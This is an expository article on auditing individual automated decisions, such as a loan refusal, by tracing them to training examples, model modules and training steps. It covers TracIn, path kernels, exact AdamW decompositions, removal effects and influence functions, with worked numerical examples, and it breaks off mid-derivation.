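# Auditing individual automated decisions by tracing them to training

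## What it means to explain a decision by its training

A machine-learning model acquires its behaviour through training, in which an algorithm makes many small numerical adjustments to the model in response to examples. Tracing a decision to training means working out which examples, parts of the model and stages of training account for one output of the finished model. Much of this work began as a way to find faults in data or to study how models learn. Some researchers also hope it will let auditors check individual decisions made by systems that nobody can understand just by inspecting them.

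### One refusal, three questions

Suppose a lender uses a neural network to estimate each applicant's chance of default. The lender declines everyone whose estimate is above a chosen cut-off, as in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and a declined applicant asks why.

A loan applicant may want to know which entries on her form pushed the estimate up. Feature attribution answers that by giving each input a score. In *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018), researchers applied three such methods to a lending network and found that the scores depended on the reference point against which a method compares the applicant. She may instead want to know which computation inside the network turned her entries into a number. Mechanistic interpretability tries to answer that by reverse-engineering trained networks, and according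 to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it mostly treats the model as a fixed object. Or she may want to know why the network responds to those entries in that way. Pfahler and Morik (2022) address this last question in *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* by asking why the model *learned* to compute an output, instead of the usual question of why it computed that output.

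The difference matters in a case like redlining, the example used in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016). A lender leaves race out of its housing-loan decisions but keeps the postcode, which stands in for race in a segregated city. Feature attribution could identify the postcode as a factor, and an analysis of the computation could show where the lender's network combines postcode with income. Neither would explain why an applicant's postcode counts against her, which requires examining the past loans used to train the network.

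*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods for scoring inputs, training data and model components share the same techniques (perturbing something, taking gradients, fitting a linear approximation) and differ mainly in what they score. A gradient-based score therefore can't be interpreted until its user has specified which of these it scores.

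In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) grant that asking why a model did X on input Y is useful for product assurance and compliance, but they consider the question scientifically limited and would rather ask why the model developed the behaviour. Tracing one refusal to training falls somewhat awkwardly between these two questions, since it explains a single case by a history that shaped every case.

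### What happens during training

A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The lender's network starts with random parameters, so its first estimates are useless. The lender then feeds it records of past loans, each with a label that gives the outcome. A loss function measures how far the estimate for a record is from its label. For a borrower who defaulted, an estimate of 30% produces a larger loss than one of 90%. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. An update lowers the loss by moving every parameter slightly in the opposite direction to its gradient entry. The learning rate, written η, scales the size of the update.

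In practice, each update averages the gradients from a batch of records. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into a change in the parameters. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent, subtracts η times the gradient. AdamW, a common choice for large models, also keeps running averages of earlier gradients, so an example keeps moving the parameters for some updates after the network last processed it. It also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, and no particular example causes this change.

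Engineers usually save copies of the parameters at intervals during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. A module is any named part of the network, such as a layer or a group of parameters. A training event is the use of one example in one update. A training run is one actual history of training, with its own data order, random choices and settings. If a lender trains the same network on the same loans in a different order, that is a second run, and it may produce a different answer for the same applicant.

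Whoever trains the model can inspect all of this. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that the architecture, data, objective and update rule are explicit, and that an experimenter can record every parameter and gradient during training. It attributes the difficulty of understanding deep learning to complexity rather than opacity. The hope of auditing decisions through training rests on the same observation, because if every step was known arithmetic, it should be possible to work through the calculation afterwards.

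### The effect of one update

Suppose the optimiser takes one plain gradient step on example k. The parameters θ change by −η times the gradient of the loss on k. When the parameters move only slightly, the output f on some other input x changes by roughly the gradient of f(x) times that movement. Putting the two together gives

$$f_{\text{after}}(x) - f_{\text{before}}(x) \approx -\eta \; \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell_k$$

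Here η controls the size of the update. The first gradient measures how sensitive the applicant's score is to each parameter. The second determines the direction and size of example k's push on each parameter. The minus sign appears because the update moves the parameters against this second gradient. The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. It is zero if example k changed only parameters that do not affect the applicant's score.

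Some invented numbers may help. Let the model be as simple as possible: late payments per year times one parameter, plus the ratio of debt to income times another, plus a fixed constant. The result is the log-odds of default, a scale on which higher means likelier. Example k is a past borrower with 1 late payment a year and debts of twice her income, who defaulted although the model had put the chance at only 30%. The usual loss for yes-or-no labels then has the gradient (0.3 − 1) × (1, 2), or (−0.7, −1.4). The new applicant has 0.5 late payments a year and debts of 1.5 times her income, so the gradient of her score is (0.5, 1.5). The dot product is −2.45. With η at 0.1 her score rises by 0.245, which would take an estimate of 20% to about 24%. If the cut-off is 22%, this one training event has turned an approval into a refusal. (Real learning rates are usually far smaller, and real networks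 go through a great many updates, so one event will rarely be decisive.)

The loss gradient in this example is the gap between estimate and outcome (−0.7) multiplied by the gradient of the score for borrower k. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, generalises this by writing the one-step effect as the product of the gap on the example just learned, the similarity between the two inputs, and a factor that adjusts for the model's current prediction on x. A past loan that the network already predicts well therefore hardly changes the applicant's score, even if the two borrowers are identical on paper. The similarity depends on which parameters affect the model's predictions for the two inputs, though Ren finds that it usually agrees with human judgement. When he gave a network that reads handwritten digits a single update on a "4", it then put more probability on "4" when shown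 a 9, which looks rather like a 4, while its prediction for a 0 barely changed. The sum of such similarities over a whole training run is called a path kernel.

Ren puts the approximation's error at the order of η², small enough to ignore over one step or a few, but concedes that the neglected terms can matter over the long run. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested the approximation on a digit-reading network with 240,000 parameters. For each update, they compared the predicted and actual change in loss on 100 test images, and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence about single steps in one small network, but little evidence about the sum of many thousands of steps, because the correlation can be high even when the errors all have the same sign and accumulate.

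### Three ways to divide the total

Researchers decompose a decision by module, by data and by learning time, and the formula can be split in all three ways. A dot product is a sum over parameters, so it splits by module. In the invented case, 0.035 of the rise came through the parameter for late payments and 0.21 through the one for debt. A batch gradient is an average over examples, so it splits by example. A run is a sequence of updates, so the total splits by learning time, meaning the position of an update within the run. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) arranges all the pieces in one large table, called a "tensor of influences", with an entry for every combination of training step, parameter and training example. An auditor could then add up the relevant entries to find how much the loans from one region raised this applicant's score through the last layer in the second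 half of training.

The data axis is complicated because the members of a batch change the model together. Garima and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss among them, so they used the one-step formula, which gives each of b members its own dot product divided by b. Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022), in *Responsibility*, attribute the whole change to every member of the batch, and acknowledge that this may not always be appropriate. Pfahler and Morik found that dividing the updates from ordinary batches gave unusable values, so they changed the training procedure. Each batch held examples of only one class, and its update could at least be attributed to that class. In the lender's case, each batch would contain only defaulters or only people who repaid. These rules divide the effect differently and may not single out the same past loans.

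The same example can influence a network more or less depending on when the network is trained on it. Biderman and colleagues note that data seen later in training influences the model more. Garima and colleagues saw a related effect when they used influence scores to find mislabelled pictures. Scores from an early checkpoint brought up relatively more deer and frogs, while scores from a later one brought up relatively more trucks. They suspect that the network learns different classes at different times. An auditor with only one checkpoint may therefore get a list skewed toward some classes.

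### What an audit of one decision is for

Researchers want such decompositions for different purposes, the most modest of which is explanation. Khadivpour and colleagues propose showing users the training example that most shaped the model's response, to tell them what the system had learned. In lending, this raises a privacy problem because the example is somebody else's credit history. Pfahler and Morik, who mention automated credit scoring, suggest showing totals per class where privacy rules out showing individual examples.

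Another purpose is to find the source of an output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes that if a language model prints what looks like someone's home address, whoever audits the training data will want to know which document it came from. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) gives copyright as another reason to trace the source.

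Assigning responsibility for a decision goes further than explaining it. Khadivpour and colleagues use "responsible" in a causal sense, defining the most responsible example as the one that most altered the model's most strongly activated weight. Accountability may lie with the people who collected a past borrower's record, labelled it or chose to train on it, but not with the record itself. No decomposition can identify those people without separate records of who did what.

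There is at least some direct evidence for correction. Garima and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of a standard set of small photographs, trained a network on it and ranked the pictures by influence. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, against less than half for two rival methods. But the ranking measured each picture's influence on the network's loss on that same picture, so the result supports cleaning a dataset more than tracing a disputed decision. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) is closer to the applicant's situation because it tests which training data one would have to remove to change a given decision.

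Certification has the strictest standard. It is a formal statement, backed by evidence that others can check, that a system meets a stated requirement, so a plausible explanation of one refusal would not be enough.

Most existing audits examine a system's behaviour across many people rather than single decisions. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) adopts Birhane and colleagues' definition of an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. Adler and colleagues measure a feature's influence by how far a model's accuracy over a whole dataset falls once they have obscured the feature. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) looks for bias in a government risk-profiling system, and cites New York City's requirement of independent audits for automated hiring tools. Such averages can show no problem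 even when one applicant is refused because of a few mislabelled loans. A refusal can also be defensible in a system that treats a whole neighbourhood unfairly.

Auditors can examine a single case from outside, such as by checking whether the recommendation changes when they change the applicant's race on the form. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes such tests and their limits, including that they cannot be used to identify a remedy. An outside test might satisfy an applicant with a legal right to an explanation, but a lender who has to repair the model will need more information, which a trace to training might provide.

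### Four views and what divides them

Exact accounting, as in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023), divides a model's final output among the events of its actual training run, with nothing left over. Counterfactual attribution, which *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought to modern networks, concerns what the output would have been if some of the data had been missing or different. Learning-dynamics theory looks for general laws of training and, as Simon and colleagues present it, aims mostly at coarse statistics rather than individual cases. A fourth approach is to examine the finished model directly, or to build models that give supporting examples with their decisions.

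Researchers disagree about whether a decomposition is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the output, given a stated question. They also disagree about whether anyone can compute one for a model with billions of parameters. It is also unsettled whether the result helps an applicant or an investigator judge the decision better than they could without it. Even a trace that is faithful, feasible to compute and helpful might fall short of the evidence required for a certificate.

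## A decision as an exact sum over training events

Adding up the one-step formula's predictions over a whole training run only approximates the history of an applicant's score. An auditor would rather have an exact account, in which the untrained network's score for the applicant plus the contributions of training equals the score she received. Such accounts exist, and since 2020 researchers have extended them from an idealised kind of training to the optimisers that engineers use.

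### Adding up the updates

Every update adds something to the parameters, so the final parameters equal the starting ones plus all the updates. Pfahler and Morik apply this to the hidden layers of a network. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and then passes the result through a nonlinear function. If an engineer saves the change Δ that each training step t made to that matrix, the layer's result before the nonlinear function is

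$$W h = W_0 h + \sum_t \Delta_t h$$

where h is what the layer receives from the layers below when the finished network processes the applicant's form. Each training step now has a share in what the layer computes. Pfahler and Morik rank the steps by how far each share points in the same direction as the total. (Their own formula leaves out W₀, the random starting weights, which a complete account has to include.)

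This sum is exact because matrix multiplication is linear, but it covers only one layer at a time and treats h, the output of the trained layers below, as fixed. A past loan that changed the applicant's score mainly through the lower layers would get little credit in the top layer's sum, and the sums for separate layers do not add up to the score. When Pfahler and Morik applied the method to a 16-layer image classifier, the later layers showed clear differences between classes, while the earlier ones hardly did. They also point out that the most influential examples need not belong to the predicted class, since an example from another class that the network got wrong can cause a large correction. The records that most shaped a refused applicant's score might therefore include loans to borrowers who repaid.

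TracIn, the method that Garima and colleagues used to find mislabelled pictures, covers all layers at once. It works with the loss on the query (the input whose result needs explaining) instead of the output. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, write the version that uses K saved checkpoints as

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_k; z) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_k; z')$$

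Here z is a training example, z′ is the query, and θ_k and η_k are the parameters and learning rate at checkpoint k. A positive value means that training on z tended to lower the loss on z′. The formula is approximate because it treats the query's gradient as constant during an update and uses a few checkpoints to represent all the updates between them. It also needs a label for the query, but in lending nobody finds out whether a declined applicant would have repaid. An auditor could use the model's predicted label instead, but would then be explaining the model's confidence in its own prediction.

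### Domingos's path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, considered the whole training path. A kernel machine is an older type of model that makes predictions by comparing a new input with stored training examples:

$$y = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b$$

The kernel K measures how similar the query x is to training example i, a_i is a learned weight for that example, and b is a constant. Such a model is fairly easy to audit because every past borrower has a fixed weight, and an applicant's score depends on how closely she resembles each of them.

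Domingos assumed an infinitely small learning rate, so that the parameters move along a smooth curve. The one-step formula then becomes a rate of change:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -\sum_i L'_i(t) \; \nabla_\theta y(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta y(x_i)$$

L′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the model's output for that example. If the output is the log-odds of default, this is the gap between the estimate and the outcome. Integrating over the training period gives the total change in the query's output. To make this look like a kernel machine, Domingos multiplied and divided each term by the integral of the dot product alone, which is the path kernel K(x, xᵢ). The rest of the term becomes aᵢ, an average of −L′ᵢ over training that gives more weight to moments when the two inputs had more similar gradients.

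He concluded that a network's weights are in effect a "superposition of the training examples", and doubted the common view that deep learning works by discovering new representations of data.

The main objection is that the averaging in aᵢ depends on the query, so the same past borrower has a different coefficient for each applicant. The term b, the untrained network's output, also varies between applicants. Domingos acknowledged both points in a remark after his proof, but they considerably weaken the comparison to a kernel machine. If the coefficients can change with the query, almost any function can be written in this form by choosing coefficients that fit. The coefficients can also be unstable because K is the denominator of aᵢ. The dot products in K can be positive at some moments and negative at others, so K may be near zero even when its parts are large.

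Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call this dependence "difficult to interpret" and suggest stopping before the division. They observe that the network's rate of change at any one instant is a kernel machine, with coefficients that are the same for every query. The difficulty arises only when the whole training history is compressed into a single coefficient per example.

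For an audit of one decision, I think the objection matters less than it first appears to.

The score contains the product of aᵢ and K, which is the same whether or not anyone splits it into two factors. But one fixed list of weights and one fixed measure of similarity do not explain every decision.

The theorem's assumption of an infinitely small learning rate is a bigger problem. Courtois and colleagues put practical learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.1. Their version of the theorem for steps of that size has an error term that grows with the sum of the squared learning rates, so the contributions of the training events no longer add up exactly to the decision.

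### Making the sum exact

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* removes this error by holding the training gradient fixed during each step and averaging the query's gradient over the step. An update computes the training gradient once, at the parameters where the step begins, and then moves the parameters in a straight line. The query's gradient changes along that line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, its average multiplied by the change in parameters equals the actual change in output, however large the step.

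The invented model f(x) = v·w·x has two parameters, so it is small enough to check by hand. It starts with w = 1 and v = 0.5, which gives an output of 0.5 for the query x = 1. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. The model trains first on example A (x = 1, y = 2) and then on example B (x = 2, y = 0).

On A the output is 0.5, an error of −1.5. The gradient is −1.5 × 0.5 = −0.75 for w and −1.5 × 1 = −1.5 for v, so the update raises w to 1.075 and v to 0.65. The query's output is now 1.075 × 0.65 = 0.69875, a rise of 0.19875. On B the output is twice that, 1.3975, which is also the error because the target is zero. The gradients are 1.3975 × 0.65 × 2 = 1.81675 for w and 1.3975 × 1.075 × 2 = 3.004625 for v. The update lowers w to 0.893325 and v to 0.3495375, and the query's output falls to 0.31225.

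Each change in the output can be split between the parameters w and v. At x = 1, the output's sensitivity to w is v, and its sensitivity to v is w. During the update on A, v averaged 0.575 while w rose by 0.075, so the change in w contributed 0.0431. Over the same update, w averaged 1.0375 while v rose by 0.15, so the change in v contributed 0.1556. The same calculation for B gives −0.0908 through w and −0.2957 through v.

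| | Through w | Through v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output before training | | | 0.5000 |
| Example A | 0.0431 | 0.1556 | 0.1988 |
| Example B | −0.0908 | −0.2957 | −0.3865 |
| Output after training | | | 0.3123 |

(The entries are rounded, so the row for A appears to be out by 0.0001.)

Using the query's gradient at the start of each step would have given 0.1875 for A and −0.4411 for B, and a final output of 0.2464, which is about a fifth too low. If a lender declined every applicant with an output above 0.3, this approximation would explain an approval when the applicant was actually declined. The error is larger here because the learning rate is large.

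The training run determines the total for each update, but the split between w and v depends on the path assumed between the old and new parameters. If w had moved first and v afterwards, A's contribution would have been 0.0375 through w and 0.1613 through v, with the same total. A straight line is the natural choice because an update changes all the parameters together, but the training run does not require it. B's entry also depends on where A had left the parameters, so an auditor cannot use it to determine what effect B would have had without A.

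The exact formula also partly answers the objection to Domingos. In general it gives a separate kernel machine for every training step, but these combine into a single one if the derivative of the loss on each example stays constant during training. For a classifier this is true when the output is the logarithm of each class's probability and every label names one class, because the loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class. Each example then has a fixed coefficient, and the kernel reflects how well the network already predicted the example, since the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the prediction improves.

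The untrained network must also give the same output for every input, which the researchers arrange by setting the last layer's weights to zero. They also have to label each input as a training point or a query, because the formula computes the two gradients differently. As a result, the kernel may not be continuous.

### The decomposition for AdamW

Eichin and colleagues extend the exact sum to AdamW, with its running averages and weight decay. The derivation starts by writing the final output as the initial output plus the change during each of N updates:

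$$f_{\theta_N}(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) + \sum_{s=0}^{N-1} \left[ f_{\theta_{s+1}}(x) - f_{\theta_s}(x) \right]$$

All the intermediate outputs cancel, so this is true of any training run. Each bracket equals the query's average gradient over the step, here called g, multiplied by the movement of the parameters:

$$f_{\theta_{s+1}}(x) - f_{\theta_s}(x) = g_s(x) \cdot (\theta_{s+1} - \theta_s), \qquad g_s(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_s + t(\theta_{s+1} - \theta_s)}(x) \, dt$$

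The next step is to substitute the movement that AdamW produces:

$$\theta_{s+1} - \theta_s = -\alpha_s \left( \frac{\hat m_{s+1}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{s+1}} + \epsilon} + \lambda \theta_s \right)$$

The learning rate at step s is α. The vector m̂ is a running average of gradients, corrected for starting at zero, and the constant β₁ determines how slowly old gradients fade from it. The vector v̂ is a running average of squared gradients, which makes the optimiser take smaller steps in parameters whose gradients have recently been large. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, with strength λ.

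The running average m̂ is a weighted sum of past batch gradients, and each batch gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of its members. Substituting both sums separates the examples:

$$f_{\theta_N}(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) - \sum_{k} \sum_{s} g_s(x) \cdot u_s(k) - \sum_{s} g_s(x) \cdot \alpha_s \lambda \theta_s$$

$$u_s(k) = \sum_{i \le s,\; k \in B_i} \frac{\alpha_s (1-\beta_1)\beta_1^{\,s-i}}{1-\beta_1^{s+1}} \; c_{i,k} \; \frac{\nabla_\theta \ell_k(\theta_i)}{\sqrt{\hat v_{s+1}} + \epsilon}$$

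Here u is the part of the movement at step s that comes from example k. B is the batch at step i, and c is the example's weight in that batch, usually one divided by the batch size. Splitting each dot product by parameter gives the entries of the tensor of influences. Weight decay has its own entries, which don't belong to any example.

This also solves the problem of dividing an exact change among the members of a batch, which Garima and colleagues left open. The output changes by g times the movement, and the movement is a sum over members, so each member's share is g times its term in that sum.

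With momentum, the entry for step s includes examples that the network processed earlier and that still affect the running average of gradients. Eichin and colleagues set β₁ to 0.98 for one small transformer, and at that value a gradient keeps over 80% of its initial weight ten steps later. To find the contribution of one training event, an auditor has to regroup the entries by the step at which the network processed each example. The formula allows this because the sum over i is explicit.

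How the sum is divided among examples is still partly a matter of convention. Eichin and colleagues expand m̂ into individual examples but leave v̂ as it is. If a past borrower's record produced an unusually large gradient, it would reduce later steps in the same parameters and so weaken the effect of other borrowers' records, but the entries for that record would not show this. Weight decay raises a similar issue because it shrinks parameters that earlier examples helped to build, and the account lists the shrinkage separately instead of deducting it from those examples.

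A refusal results from comparing a score with a cut-off. That comparison has no useful gradient, so an auditor would decompose the score instead. Eichin and colleagues show that the same derivation works for any differentiable function of the output, such as the loss or the margin between two classes, and for the values inside hidden layers. The training events that matter most for the log-odds may not be the ones that matter most for the probability, because an update that moves the log-odds by a fixed amount changes the probability a lot near 50% and very little near 99%.

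The case for this kind of accounting is strongest when the dispute concerns one actual model. The accounting describes the training run that produced the applicant's score, without relying on hypothetical runs. It attributes the score to data, modules and time in a single calculation, so the three views cannot contradict one another. Anyone with the saved run can check the result by adding up the entries and comparing the total with the score. An estimate of influence has no comparable total that would reveal missing contributions.

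### Reading the account by example, module or time

Eichin and colleagues obtain each view by summing over the other axes. Summing over steps and parameters gives one number per training example. Summing over examples, steps and the parameters within each layer shows how much of the change came through that layer. Summing over examples and parameters gives a timeline, with one number per training step.

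In the two-parameter model, the rows of the table give the data view and the columns give the module view. Training lowered the output by 0.0477 through w and by 0.1401 through v. The time view is identical to the data view here because each update used one example.

The two updates moved the output by a combined 0.585, but the net change was only −0.1877. A long training run may involve far more cancellation, and a layer whose total is near zero could have raised the score early on and lowered it later. Eichin and colleagues therefore also define an "accumulated importance", which takes absolute values before adding across predictions and outputs. It shows where there was a lot of activity, but its values no longer sum to the score. An auditor who reports that a layer was "important" would need to say which measure they used.

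### Checking the account against the model

The theorem is exact, but a computer has to approximate the integral in g by evaluating the query's gradient at points along each update. To find out how many points this takes, Eichin and colleagues added up all the entries and compared the reconstructed outputs with the trained model's. They used three small networks: one that tells cats from dogs, one that reads handwritten digits, and a transformer that does modular addition, in which sums wrap round to zero at 113.

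With 10 points per update, the reconstruction matched 99.7% of the cat-and-dog network's decisions and 99.8% of the digit reader's, but only 74.8% of the transformer's. An auditor of the transformer would therefore have been explaining the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, though this failure is easy to detect. With 100 points, the reconstruction matched every decision of all three, and the difference between the output distributions was zero to the precision reported.

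Matching the output shows that the entries add up, but not that each one is right. An account that divided the total change equally among all the training examples would also match the output, so the individual entries need separate evidence.

The pruning test provides some of that evidence for the module view. Eichin and colleagues ranked the digit reader's parameters by importance and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero, leaving the output layer intact. They compared this with a popular method that removes the smallest weights and retrains the network after each round. With between 70% and 99% of the parameters removed, the two methods had similar accuracy, although pruning by importance involved no retraining. The network pruned by importance also produced outputs closer to the original network's at every pruning level.

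This is fairly good evidence that the scores identify important parameters. The closeness to the original network is less impressive than it sounds, because retraining naturally moves a network away from its original state. The test also measures importance across many predictions, so it doesn't show that the scores are right for any single one. For the data view, Eichin and colleagues report less promising results when they use the scores to predict the effect of removing training examples.

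### A study of grokking

The most detailed application so far concerns grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly begins to get unseen examples right. Eichin and colleagues trained the modular-addition transformer on 4,000 sums and tested it on 2,000 others. By about step 800, it got almost all of the training sums right but almost none of the unseen ones. By step 1,939, it got all of the unseen sums right.

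Nanda and colleagues had earlier described three stages: the network memorises, then forms a general mechanism, and then weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution. The decomposition suggests a somewhat different final stage. During memorisation, most of the influence came through the decoder, the last layer, which turns the network's internal values into an answer. Next, the attention layer and the first of two further linear layers became more influential. The embedding, which turns the input numbers into internal values, began to matter only after that. Eichin and colleagues infer that the middle layers developed a general way of representing the sums and the outer layers then adjusted to it.

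They tested this by putting the finished network's attention layer and first linear layer into a new, otherwise random network and training it. The new network generalised within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase. Transferring only the attention layer had the same effect. Layers from step 1,539 also worked, with slightly lower final accuracy. In a second experiment, they put the finished network's outer layers into unfinished checkpoints. This raised accuracy by more than 15%, while other combinations of layers lowered it.

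The swaps are good evidence for the account of the middle and outer layers, and stronger evidence than the decomposition alone, because they intervene on the network. They confirm a hypothesis that the decomposition suggested, but they don't test the size of any particular entry.

In the same study's data view, each training sum affected predictions broadly at every stage of training. Later, a cyclic pattern also emerged, with each sum having more influence on other sums at certain regular distances from it. Near the end, the strongest cycle was 113 long, matching the arithmetic of the task. The explanation for one answer therefore lay in a pattern across thousands of examples. If a lending network behaves similarly, a list of the five most influential past loans could be accurate and still leave out most of what produced the score. But modular addition is an unusually regular task, and lending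 data may behave differently.

### Curvature, chance and repeated computation

Two papers from 2026 add detail that these accounts leave out. In *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) work out the main error that arises when training takes finite steps instead of following Domingos's smooth path. The error depends on the curvature of the loss. Where the loss curves sharply, the gradient changes considerably within a step, so the parameters end up at a different point than they would on the smooth path.

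Their correction is a second kernel, multiplied by half the learning rate. Like the first, it compares the gradients of the query and a training example, but it gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply. The remaining error is of the order of the learning rate squared. The exact methods already include this correction in the average along each step, but separating it could let an auditor see how much of a past loan's contribution came from the size of the steps.

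For training with random batches, Guo and colleagues' formula gives the average prediction over all the batches that could have been drawn. It includes an extra term, which combines the variation between batches with the curvature of the model's output and grows as the batches get smaller. An applicant's refusal came from one particular sequence of batches, so the formula does not account for it as the exact sum does. It might help show whether the lender's training procedure tends to refuse her or whether she was unlucky in that run. They also estimate how far a single run's prediction is likely to fall from the average. Their assumptions exclude networks with ReLU, a common activation function with a kink at zero. Eichin and colleagues' theorem also formally requires smoothness, though they handle the kinks by convention.

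Kaissis and colleagues divide influence differently, by stages of the model's own computation. They study looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers to an input several times before producing an output. The block's gradient is a sum with one term per pass, so TracIn's score also splits into one part per pass, and the parts add up to the original score. The "steps" in their method, step-decomposed influence, are these passes through the block, not training steps.

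The split can reveal effects that a single score hides, such as a training example that helps in the early passes and does equal harm in the later ones. In one experiment, a looped transformer had to decide whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. On a string that alternated between 0 and 1, influence rose and fell every four passes. Kaissis and colleagues then examined the network's internal state and found that it cycled through four positions. When they replaced the final readout with a lookup table based on those positions, the modified network was right on every held-out alternating string and on about 93% of the ordinary test strings.

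On Sudoku puzzles with more blanks, influence lasted into later passes and extra passes improved accuracy most. In a chat model with 328 million parameters, the last pass usually accounted for at least half of the influence on school mathematics problems.

These results use TracIn, so they share its approximations. Kaissis and colleagues caution that with momentum or adaptive optimisers, the scores measure how similar gradients are along the training path and do not faithfully reconstruct what the optimiser did. The same split should also work with the exact decomposition for AdamW, since the query's gradient in a looped model is still a sum over passes.

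## What would have changed without the data

In the two-parameter example, training on example A raised the query's output by 0.1988, according to the exact sum. Without A in training, though, the output would have been 0.27 instead of 0.3123, only 0.042 lower. Training on A raised the output, which increased the model's error on B, and the update on B then removed most of what A had added.

Many researchers think the second number is the one that explains a decision. On this view, a past loan is responsible for a refusal only if the applicant would have got a different result without that loan in the training data. Courts apply a similar test when they ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's act. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) takes its version of the test from the potential outcomes framework in statistics, which defines the effect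 of a treatment as the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it. Only one of these outcomes ever happens, so researchers have to estimate the other or find it by experiment.

The removal effect of some data is the output the model would have had without that data, minus its actual output. With two examples it is easy to retrain and find out:

| | Accounting contribution | Output without it | Removal effect |
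|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0.1988 | 0.2700 | −0.0423 |
| Example B | −0.3865 | 0.6988 | 0.3865 |
| Both | −0.1877 | 0.5000 | 0.1877 |

B came last, so its removal effect is its accounting contribution with the sign reversed. For A, the two differ by a factor of almost five, which can change an auditor's conclusion. If the lender declines everyone with an output above 0.2, an auditor who subtracted A's accounting contribution would get 0.1135 and conclude that A had caused the refusal. But retraining without A gives 0.27, so the lender would have declined the applicant anyway.

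Removal effects are useful in an audit because anyone with the data and enough computing power can check them by retraining the model. They also correspond to a remedy available to a lender, deleting a bad record and retraining.

The effects of removing individual training examples also don't add up. The separate effects of A and B sum to 0.344, but removing both changes the output by only 0.188. Redundancy is a more serious problem. If fifty nearly identical loans led the network to count a postcode against applicants, removing any one of them might change nothing, and the test would then miss the influence of all fifty. An auditor can remove them as a group, but has to decide which loans belong in it.

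### The average run and the actual run

A second training run on the same data can produce a different model, so the question "what if this loan had been missing?" can be about either the average over all the training runs the lender might have carried out or the run that produced the model in use.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why the distinction limits what a method can achieve. Let w be a list of weights, one per training example, with 0 for an example left out and 1 for one included. Let f(w) be the output after training with those weights, and f̂(w) a method's prediction of it. The expected squared error is

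$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\right] = \left(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(w)]$$

A better method can shrink the first term, but no attribution to data can reduce the second, which comes from chance in training. If the researcher fixes the starting parameters, the data order and every other random choice, the second term vanishes and a method could in principle predict the output exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model data attribution.

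Khadivpour and colleagues had earlier objected that methods which approximate leaving an example out are meant to find something objectively true of the dataset, while the examples that shaped a particular model may be different. They therefore stopped asking what would change if an example were removed and tallied weight changes instead. Single-model attribution meets their objection while still estimating the effect of removing an example.

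An applicant who disputes her own refusal needs the single-run answer, while a regulator asking whether a lender's data tends to produce such refusals would want the average. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, a perfect method for single runs would also give the average if repeated over many random seeds, but a method that is right on average can still be wrong about every individual model.

### Influence functions

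Retraining once for every past loan is infeasible for most models, so researchers estimate the effect of removing each loan instead. Koh and Liang (2017) do this with influence functions, a calculus-based method they adapted from robust statistics. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) gives the derivation.

Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise R, the average loss over N examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. At the new minimum, the gradient of the combined loss must again be zero:

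$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(z; \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

The gradient of R was zero at the old minimum, so near it the gradient is approximately H(θ̂_ε − θ̂). H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in every direction. Solving for the movement gives −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z). Leaving z out altogether means setting ε to −1/N, and multiplying by the gradient of the query's output gives the estimated removal effect:

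$$\Delta f(x) \approx \frac{1}{N} \, \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

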